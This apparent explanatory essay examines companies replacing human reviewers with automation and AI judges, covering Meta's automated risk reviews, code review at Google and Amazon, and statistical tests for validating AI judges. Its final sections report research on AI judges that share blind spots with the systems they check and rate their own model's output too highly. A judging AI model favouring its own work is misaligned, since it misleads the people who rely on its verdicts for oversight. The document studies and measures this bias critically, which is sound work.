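Meta's reviewers used to assess whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. No feature could go out to billions of users until they approved it. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

Under the new process, the team that builds a product fills in a questionnaire about it. In most cases the team then receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements and launches the product. A person no longer reviews the project by default, but only if it involves new risks or the team wants more advice.

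The product team therefore describes the product, influences whether a specialist sees it, and vouches for the fixes. Under the factory rules described earlier, a contractor can't approve lighter inspection of its own goods. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

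### Why the answers matter so much

Meta's process, as NPR described it, relied on what the team wrote about its product, whereas ChestLink analyses the X-rays themselves to determine which ones need a radiologist.

Suppose Meta reviews 20,000 projects a year, and 1,000 of them need a specialist's review. If the teams' answers reveal the problem in only 800 of those, the other 200 launch without that review, even if the specialists do perfect work on every project they receive.

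This can happen without anyone lying. A team building a chatbot might say it keeps conversations private because users have to press a button to share them. A specialist might ask whether users will understand the button. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes a real case of such confusion. Meta's AI app showed users' questions on a public feed, including questions about a rash and about ongoing legal cases, and many of the users didn't know their questions were public. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji don't say what kind of review the feature had gone through.

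Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. That is the right safeguard, but its value depends on the size of the sample. Suppose software handles 18,000 of the 20,000 projects and lets through a serious flaw in one of every 500, or 36 in all. If auditors read a random 5% of those projects, their sample has about a one in six chance of containing none of the 36. Any flaws they find may already have reached users.

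### Meta's objections to NPR's account

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle novel and complex ones. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since even a product for teenagers involves some routine decisions. In that case, which decisions people still review would depend largely on who classifies them as routine.

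Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in an interview that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". In his account, staff write rules in advance for common situations, such as when a product must delete data, and the software applies them. Anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

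Sherman has a point, since software will probably apply a fixed rule, such as deleting a certain kind of record after 90 days, more reliably than a busy reviewer who has to remember it. But people also wrote the averaging formula that Australia used to calculate false debts. A sound rule can do harm when software applies it to a case its writers didn't anticipate, and new products create many such cases.

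### The critics' case

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that an AI model trained on Meta's past reviews would learn to approve whatever Meta approved before, and that AI can't identify new risks. The first argument is serious if Meta uses such a model, but it is weaker against the fixed rules Sherman describes. The second probably overstates the limits of current models, though a questionnaire can easily leave out the fact that would reveal a new risk.

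Some of their evidence also counts against human review. They cite an internal policy that let Meta's chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Human review did not prevent this, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the policy.

A better argument for the reviewers is that they could object. A former Meta executive told NPR that launching faster with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" creates higher risks. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji add that automation removes employees who might push back or become whistleblowers. Comparing the software's decisions with the reviewers' would miss this benefit, because a team that expects an argument may drop a bad idea before review.

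Katie Harbath, a former Facebook employee who worked on public policy there for ten years, told NPR that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company can't be both fast and careful without more AI. She also wanted people to check the systems.

### The Federal Trade Commission's order

Meta has less freedom over privacy than most companies because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has supervised it since a 2012 agreement about its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told NPR that Meta must therefore review its products for privacy. The FTC's 2019 order, which followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, requires this review before Meta releases a new or modified product.

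Meta therefore can't stop reviewing privacy or postpone the reviews until after launch. It is less clear whether a questionnaire and an instant answer count as a review. Neither NPR's report nor Meta's public statements mention the FTC approving the change. The order concerns personal information, so it does little to protect the reviews that looked for violent content or falsehoods.

Users in the European Union may notice less of a difference. An internal announcement said that decisions about their products and data would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

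### Meta's programme in 2026

In March 2026 Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, who had announced the change to staff a year earlier, described the new system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, and scans product proposals and code for problems while teams are still building. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

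Scanning the code could fix part of the routing problem. If a team writes that its feature doesn't use location data but the code requests it, a scan can detect the contradiction. A scan would be less likely to detect the problem with the chatbot's share button, because users could misunderstand the button even if the code worked as intended.

Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts are "double checking for accuracy". That could mean an expert checks every result before launch, or somebody looks at a few of them months later. Protti calls the benefits clear but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the software misses more risks than the reviewers did.

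Meta's other figures don't show how well software judges the risks of new products. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019 and has over 3,000 people working mainly on it, but these figures measure effort rather than results. In 2025 Meta said that language models were outperforming people in some areas of content moderation. But judging whether a post breaks a written rule is a different task from predicting how people will misuse a product that doesn't exist yet. A more relevant test would be to run the software on old proposals for products that later caused trouble and count how many it flags.

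### What a second engineer adds

Before an engineer's change becomes part of a program, a colleague usually reads the changed lines. The colleague may find a bug, ask for another test, or know that a different team's software depends on the old behaviour. Code review also means that at least two people understand the change if it fails later. It also makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, to insert harmful code.

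Some security standards require code review. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to check their custom software for vulnerabilities before release. They may use automated tools, but if people do the checking, someone other than the author must take part and management must approve the result. SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, is stricter at its highest level for source code, which requires two trusted people to agree to each change. A company that replaced its second engineer with an AI reviewer might still comply with PCI DSS but would no longer meet SLSA's highest level.

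### How much AI-written code a person still sees

According to The Decoder, Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024. Other companies probably rely on AI less. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey in which software professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

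In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but humans remain involved. AI could still be writing most of the code, because a model can write every line of a change that a person steers. The 88% is also not a review rate, because an engineer may have approved the other 12% of changes at the end, and some of the 88% may have involved only one person, with no separate reviewer.

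AI can remove a person from code review without anyone changing the rules. When one engineer writes a change and another approves it, two people have thought about it. If an AI agent writes the change instead, only the approving engineer has read it, though the company can still say that a human reviews all its code.

The person reviewing the code also has more to read. 404 Media reports that Google employees complain that AI produces so much code that human review has become one of the main delays. They also complain that nobody fully understands the code because nobody wrote it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, also describes a shift from writing code to reviewing it, after using AI to produce an enormous code change.

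If a team's reviewers have 25 hours a week to review 100 changes, each change gets 15 minutes. If AI triples the number of changes, each gets five minutes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent only about half as long on tasks where they missed the hidden defect as on tasks where they found it. The tasks were different, but a company that triples its output without adding reviewers should expect them to miss more defects.

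#### Testing the removal of code review

An AI reviewer could relieve the bottleneck, but it may miss the same defects as the AI that wrote the code. Software companies are well placed to test this because they make many changes and often learn within days which ones fail.

A company could randomly assign routine changes to human review or to AI review alone, and count how many its engineers later have to undo. Suppose they undo 2% of the changes that people review, and the company would accept up to 3% with AI review. If the true rate with AI review is also 2%, a trial with about 2,400 changes in each group has an 80% chance of showing that AI review meets the limit, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A large company could collect that many changes in far less time than the MASAI trial needed to follow its patients.

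The count would miss defects that don't cause visible failures. A security hole may stay in a program for years before an attacker finds it, so the company should also have specialists search a sample from both groups for vulnerabilities.

### Did Amazon bring reviewers back?

Amazon's online shop had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. During one of them, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and articles in other outlets repeated this as fact.

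Amazon calls the report of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026) also reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denies requiring senior approval for junior engineers' AI-assisted work.

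Amazon seems to have tightened its controls on changes to its online shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a note to staff, obtained by CNBC, from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. According to the Financial Times, the briefing originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, suggests that the measures were temporary.

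Amazon probably added checks for some important systems, which may or may not have included the rule about senior engineers. The case is a weak example of a company restoring human review because Amazon denies the central claim.

It is also weak evidence that AI caused the failures. There were four incidents in a week, but nobody outside Amazon knows how many changes its engineers made that week or how many of those involved AI. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which could have left fewer people who knew that the wiki was out of date.

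#### Whether a sign-off would have helped

If Amazon's account is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to the one incident that involved AI. A rule covering all AI-assisted changes might have, if the engineer's mistake was a change that somebody would normally review. A senior engineer might then have spotted the bad advice. But that rule would also add work for the people who are already the bottleneck.

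Amazon puts more weight on a different weakness, that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. In February, according to GeekWire, it similarly blamed a disruption to its cloud business on badly configured access controls rather than on its AI coding tool. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocks the company for publishing two such corrections in three weeks. Even so, limiting what any one engineer or AI agent can change is a sensible remedy, because it works however tired a reviewer is and limits the damage from kinds of mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

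### Whether the company can undo the mistake

A company choosing which checks to automate should ask how bad a mistake would be and also whether anyone could reverse it. The harm from a bad release is roughly

*H* = *h* · *t* + *R*

Here *h* is the harm done per hour, *t* is the number of hours before the company notices the problem and undoes the release, and *R* is the harm that remains afterwards. Review before release can prevent all of this harm, while checking after release can only shorten *t*.

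Suppose a fault in an online checkout costs a shop $100,000 an hour. Over six hours it costs $600,000, but if monitoring software restores the old version after six minutes, it costs $10,000. Almost nothing remains to repair, so the shop may reasonably let such changes through without review by a second engineer. Now suppose a new feature publishes people's private conversations. Removing it after six minutes means fewer people will read them, but if an employer has already read what an employee wrote about an illness, the company can't undo that.

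Someone also has to notice a mistake before a company can undo it quickly. When Amazon's shop failed, more than 22,000 users reported it to the tracking site Downdetector. People whose questions appeared on Meta's public feed often didn't know this had happened, so they couldn't report it.

So the case for keeping prior review is stronger for privacy than for most code, but there are exceptions on both sides. A code change can permanently delete customers' records or send money to the wrong accounts. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Rogelberg that moving too quickly to AI-run coding could cause data loss serious enough to destroy a business. Some privacy mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a company that has stored more data than it should can delete the excess if nobody has used it.

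Meta says that it automates low-risk decisions, but a decision can look low-risk because harm is unlikely, even if that harm would be permanent. Meta could also require a team to show that it can withdraw a feature and erase its effects before the project skips human review. The team should have to show this in a trial, because a questionnaire would again rely on the team's word.

Good reviewers matter most where mistakes are hard to reverse, but requiring human review in those cases doesn't ensure that the review will be good. Meta staff reviewed and approved the company's chatbot policy, even though it could do lasting harm to children.

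Amazon also has a stronger commercial reason than Meta to correct a mistake. It loses sales within minutes when its checkout fails, and a senior vice president asks why. If Meta exposes someone's private life, most of the harm falls on that person, and Meta may be affected only if journalists or regulators find out. Meta therefore has less commercial reason to bring its reviewers back, and it has published no error rate at which it would have to.

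## Testing whether an AI judge can replace a human reviewer

An AI judge is an AI model that grades or approves outputs, often another model's. Software companies could use one to review code, and Doctronic's agreement with Utah relies on one but sets no standard for its accuracy. Researchers have developed several tests that could help set such a standard.

### How an AI judge works

A developer gives the model instructions, a rubric that describes a good output, and the item to grade, and the model returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a mapping from an item and the context supplied with it to a verdict. In the permit office, the item would be a draft letter, the context might be the city's parking rules and the applicant's form, and the verdict would be "send" or "hold". If the developer leaves out the form, the judge can't detect that the draft has the wrong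 address.

An AI judge usually either scores one item or chooses between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes drawbacks of both methods. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, and comparing 20 chatbots takes 190 pairings. Single scores may miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. A judge that replaces a permit clerk has to score drafts one at a time, so the office should expect a new judge model to change how many letters go out.

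Researchers usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, because there is no answer key for whether a letter is clear or a summary is adequate. By contrast, anyone can check whether a program sorts a list correctly by running it.

The MT-Bench study compared AI judges with people in 2023 by having both read pairs of chatbot answers and choose the better one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This suggested that AI judges could reasonably replace people in comparing chatbots. But finding the few bad drafts in a large pile is a different task, and an agreement rate of 80% or even 95% can be worthless as evidence that an AI judge can do it.

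### When most items are acceptable

Suppose clerks have carefully checked 1,000 drafts and found 50 bad ones. The office tries three judges on them.

| Judge | Bad drafts caught (of 50) | Good drafts held (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 100% |
| Lenient | 25 | 10 | 96.5% | 0.57 | 50% |
| Strict | 40 | 50 | 94.0% | 0.54 | 20% |

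The judge that approves everything agrees with the clerks on 95% of drafts but catches none of the bad ones. The strict judge catches four fifths of the bad drafts but agrees with the clerks least often of the three.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same approval rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that approves everything would agree with the clerks 95% of the time by chance, so its kappa is 0.

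Kappa exposes the useless judge, but it still ranks the lenient judge slightly above the strict one because it treats both kinds of mistake alike. If a bad letter does much more harm than a delayed good one, the office should look at the miss rate, the share of bad drafts that the judge approves. (This is 100% minus the sensitivity reported for medical tests.)

Measuring the miss rate takes many bad drafts. A random sample of 100 drafts would contain about five bad ones, and a judge that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of bad drafts in general. The office would do better to collect bad drafts from past complaints and corrections, or to plant errors in good drafts.

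### How current judges perform

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including leading models released up to April 2026, on about 541,000 judgements. On the MT-Bench comparisons, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (either answer wins, or they tie). At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement. The 85% figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, so the judges probably do much worse when ties count.

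The judges differed far more on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, while Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, had 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well it would check permit letters, so the office needs to test the judge on the office's own drafts. Norman and colleagues switched off the newer models' step-by-step reasoning, so those models may be better than these figures suggest.

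#### Order and length

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, chose the answer in its favoured position 69% of the time, compared with 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 50.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. A company that checked only for consistency would have rated it among the best judges.

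The bias can also get worse on harder items. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict when the answers swapped places in 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs. A developer can run every pair in both orders and have a person review those where the verdict changes. This doubles the cost of the AI judge, but it usually still costs far less than a human reviewer.

Early AI judges also tended to prefer longer answers. In the 2026 test, the correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length was close to zero (below 0.011) for all 21 judges, though the test used only one set of grading instructions.

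Correcting an AI judge's scores for length can do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a collection of machine-written summaries in which length correlated at 0.79 with human scores, presumably because the longer summaries left out less. Removing the effect of length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. A developer should therefore check whether human reviewers also prefer longer items before treating the judge's preference for them as a bias.

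### The alternative annotator test

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with clerks on 80% of drafts is doing well if two clerks agree on 75%, but badly if they agree on 98%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that makes this comparison and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge can replace human reviewers. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

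Suppose an AI judge and three clerks, Priya, Tom and Lena, each grade the same 100 drafts as good or bad. The office starts by leaving out Priya. For each draft, it checks whether her verdict or the judge's matches more of Tom's and Lena's verdicts. If they match equally well, the draft counts as a success for both. The office then does the same for Tom and for Lena.

| Clerk left out | Judge at least as close to the others | Clerk at least as close to the others | Clerk's lead | *p*-value |
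|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 88% | 92% | 4 points | 0.008 |
| Tom | 88% | 90% | 2 points | 0.003 |
| Lena | 88% | 98% | 10 points | 0.085 |

The judge trails every clerk but is much cheaper, so the test allows it a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 for casual online workers, 0.15 for trained staff and 0.20 for experts. With a margin of 0.15, the judge counts as beating a clerk if the data rule out a lead of 15 points or more for the clerk. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the judge as the one observed if the clerk's true lead were exactly 15 points.

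Running three tests gives the judge three chances to beat a clerk by luck, so the office applies stricter thresholds than the usual 0.05. It uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which Calderon and colleagues recommend. The procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and here compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 in turn. Tom's 0.003 and Priya's 0.008 are below their thresholds, but Lena's 0.085 is not. The judge therefore beats two of the three clerks and passes, because the test requires it to beat at least half.

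#### What a pass leaves open

When there are three clerks and only two possible verdicts, a clerk can come out ahead of the judge on a draft only if all three clerks disagree with the judge. In this example, that happened on 12 of the 100 drafts, and the judge still passed the test.

The result depends on the margin: with 0.10 instead of 0.15, the same judge would beat none of the clerks. Calderon and colleagues set a wider margin for experts because experts' time costs more. This may be sensible for labelling research data, but it would give a judge that replaces doctors an easier test than one that replaces casual workers. They also say that the margin can reflect how serious mistakes would be, and that in high-stakes uses the judge may need to beat more than half of the people it is compared with. An organisation that uses the test to remove a checkpoint should set the margin and the required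 share of wins beforehand and explain both.

The test is weakest on rare, severe errors. Suppose five of the 100 drafts are bad, all three clerks spot them, and the judge approves everything. Each clerk scores only five points higher than the judge, so under the test's rules the judge still easily beats all three. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, 89% of summaries had the top score for factual consistency, and a judge that always gave the top score would have passed.

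They offer a correction that gives more weight to items with uncommon labels. In the permit example, the five bad drafts would then count as much as the 95 good ones together, and the judge that approves everything would fail. But the result would depend heavily on five drafts. The correction also gives the same weight to a wrong parking zone and a wrongly cancelled disabled bay if the clerks label both "bad". The office would still need to measure separately how often the judge misses severe errors, using a set of drafts that contains enough of them.

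#### How often judges pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench with plain instructions. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed for colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. A hospital that looked only at an overall score could miss that difference.

The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three labels falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. It usually needs about 100 items.

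Researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Counting only the best of up to five ways of prompting each judge raised the figure to 47%, but trying several prompts on the same data also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely by task. Every judge passed at rating restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed with each other very closely.

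One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test passed the right combinations of model and prompt. It passed eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as an average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is encouraging evidence for the test, but only on a simple task with clear answers.

Both tests compare the judge with one person in a group, so passing them is not enough evidence to replace the whole group. Neither test can detect a mistake that everyone in the group makes.

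### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An office may only need to know how many of its letters are wrong, for example to decide whether the clerks should return. Even a biased AI judge can help estimate that number if people grade some of the same letters.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method, called prediction-powered inference, as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 letters and approves 96%. A clerk grades a separate random sample of 200 and approves 91%, while the judge approves 95% of those same 200. The judge's approval rate seems to be four points too high, so the office subtracts four points from 96% and estimates that 92% of its letters are good.

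corrected rate = judge's rate on all letters − (judge's rate on the sample − clerk's rate on the sample)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average, whatever the sizes of the two samples. The letters the clerk checks have to be a fair sample of all the letters. If they are only the suspicious-looking ones, the correction will be wrong unless the calculation allows for how the office chose them.

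The judge's verdicts may add little precision even when the judge usually agrees with the clerk. Suppose the two agreed on 186 of the 200 letters, or 93%. Of the other 14, the judge approved 11 that the clerk rejected and rejected three that the clerk approved. The judge's 10,000 verdicts would then improve the estimate only about as much as having the clerk grade another 37 letters. A refined version of the method, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, raises that to about 60.

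*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that the correction method can do worse than ordinary statistics when people have labelled very few items, and its software requires at least 15. Skipping the correction is riskier, because in the paper's simulations, standard tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that weren't there. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough fixes.

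The correction applies to the overall rate and doesn't identify the bad letters. The office could learn from it that 8% of its letters are wrong, which might be enough to bring back prior review, but the judge would still approve the same bad letters.

#### The limit on savings

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation, *r*, between its verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, a set of human labels gives at most the precision of a set 1/(1 − *r*²) times as large used without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a judge can save at most half of the human labels.

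Counting the judge's mistakes helps explain the result. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the answers and the wrong verdict on ten. If it caught seven of the model's ten wrong answers, it missed three, so its other seven mistakes must be false alarms, or correct answers that it marked as wrong. The number of false alarms always equals the number of wrong answers caught. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers and raises ten false alarms, and each human label is then worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

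In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, using an AI judge rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, and did so only when a strong model graded a much weaker one. The limit therefore matters most to a company testing its newest model, which may be better than any available judge. A city that uses a leading model to check a simple permit system could save more labels. A judge could also save more if it has something the graded system lacks, such as a reference answer, and this makes it more accurate than that system.

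Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models wrongly. If a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, its estimate of a model's score can be up to ten points too high or too low, and the error can differ between models. In the worst case, correctly ranking two models whose true scores differ by two points would take an agreement rate above 99%. A weak judge can even reverse the order. If every model gets right everything the judge does, and more, the best model disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score.

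### When qualified people disagree

All of these methods take human verdicts as the standard, but people often disagree for good reasons. For example, clerks might disagree about whether an accurate but curt letter is good enough to send.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that an organisation can pick the wrong judge if it forces people to choose one answer when more than one is reasonable. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are clear-cut, and the clerks consider either verdict reasonable for the other 20. If they must choose, they hold all 20 to be cautious. One judge is right on 78 of the clear drafts and approves the 20 borderline ones, so it agrees with the clerks on 78 of the 100. A weaker judge is right on only 70 of the clear drafts but holds the 20 borderline ones, so it agrees with the clerks on 90 and looks much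 better.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. The better judge would then score 98 and the weaker one 90. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of their work, they tested this on 11 grading tasks with nine commercial models. The usual method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than the ones their method chose. The extra question adds little work, but if a clerk marks both verdicts as reasonable on every hard draft, the office can't use those drafts to test the judge.

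Researchers often compare an AI judge with a combined human rating, such as the median of several people's ratings. This can make the judge look better than people, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead compare each person with the median of the others, so that people and judge face a similar target. In three sets of ratings of software work, such as the messages programmers write to explain a change, the best judge from each original study did worse overall than the human raters. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

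AI judges can seem to do better than people on items that people dispute. He et al. show that this can be an illusion by putting a person in the judge's role. They took code summaries that three people had rated, set one person's ratings aside, and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The third person also seemed to outperform those two, but only because the researchers had chosen items on which the two did badly. If an AI judge seems to beat a company's reviewers on disputed cases, the company should run the same check before handing those cases to the judge.

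An overall agreement figure can also hide how many items raters disagree on. The six raters of the programmers' messages differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half the items. He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement. A judge that matches people on the clear cases could handle those and leave the disputed ones to people, provided the office can tell which are which before anyone grades them.

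Raters can also disagree along group lines. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different views, and a judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test. A judge of hate speech could therefore pass while ignoring the views of the people the speech targets. They suggest testing the judge separately against each group, which requires at least three ratings per item from every group. If the raters' groups weren't recorded, they propose a stricter test that also fails a judge for making the ratings too uniform.

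At the other extreme, people may agree so little that the judge has almost nothing to match. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale similar to kappa, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. An office whose clerks agree that little should first clarify its rules, because replacing the clerks with a judge would make its decisions more consistent but no more correct.

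## When one AI system certifies another

Suppose the permit office wants to end its clerks' review, and its evidence is that an AI judge approved 9,950 of the last 10,000 letters. If the judge runs on the same model that drafted the letters, it may misread a parking rule the same way and approve every letter containing the mistake. The approval rate would then be high partly because the two systems are alike.

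### Two checkers with the same weakness

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faulty letters. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 10 of every 1,000 faulty letters get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of what the first missed, 60 of every 1,000 get past both.

Testing each checker alone can't distinguish these situations, because every checker catches 90% in both. To find out what the second checker adds, the office has to test it on letters the first one got wrong.

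An AI judge can miss more of a system's mistakes than a general test would suggest if both tend to misread the same rules. Suppose the drafting system gets 200 of 10,000 letters wrong, and the judge caught 90% of faulty letters in a general test. If it also catches 90% of this system's faulty letters, 20 reach applicants. If it catches only 40%, 120 reach them.

### Do models favour their own work?

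Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than the output deserves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summaries and those written by people or the other models. In every pair of models, each tended to prefer its own summaries to the other's. Both preferences couldn't be right, because the two models were judging the same summaries, so the result was evidence of bias even without human ratings.

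The models could also partly recognise their own writing. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name when the researchers swapped the labels, but the other set showed no clear effect.

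Newer models show a similar pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the model names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the models reduced the bias slightly, so hiding names doesn't remove it, and the judges were probably responding to style or content they shared with the answer.

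How often an AI judge prefers its own answer is a misleading measure of its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked that answer first overall, and by their standard Claude placed it only 0.97 places too high. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in just 30.2% of comparisons, yet still ranked it 0.73 places too high by the same standard. The other judges' rankings are an uncertain standard because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

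#### Favouritism or ignorance

Some researchers think much of this apparent favouritism has other causes. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may pick its own wrong solution because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using models of similar ability for comparison, and measured self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by almost 99%. On a broader multiple-choice test, though, seven of 11 models still showed significant self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent judges gave to their own and others' work. Three scored their own significantly higher and two significantly lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

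For an office removing its clerks, why an AI judge prefers its own answers matters less than whether it lets wrong letters through. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. The preference was harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did, they preferred their own wrong answers more strongly. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

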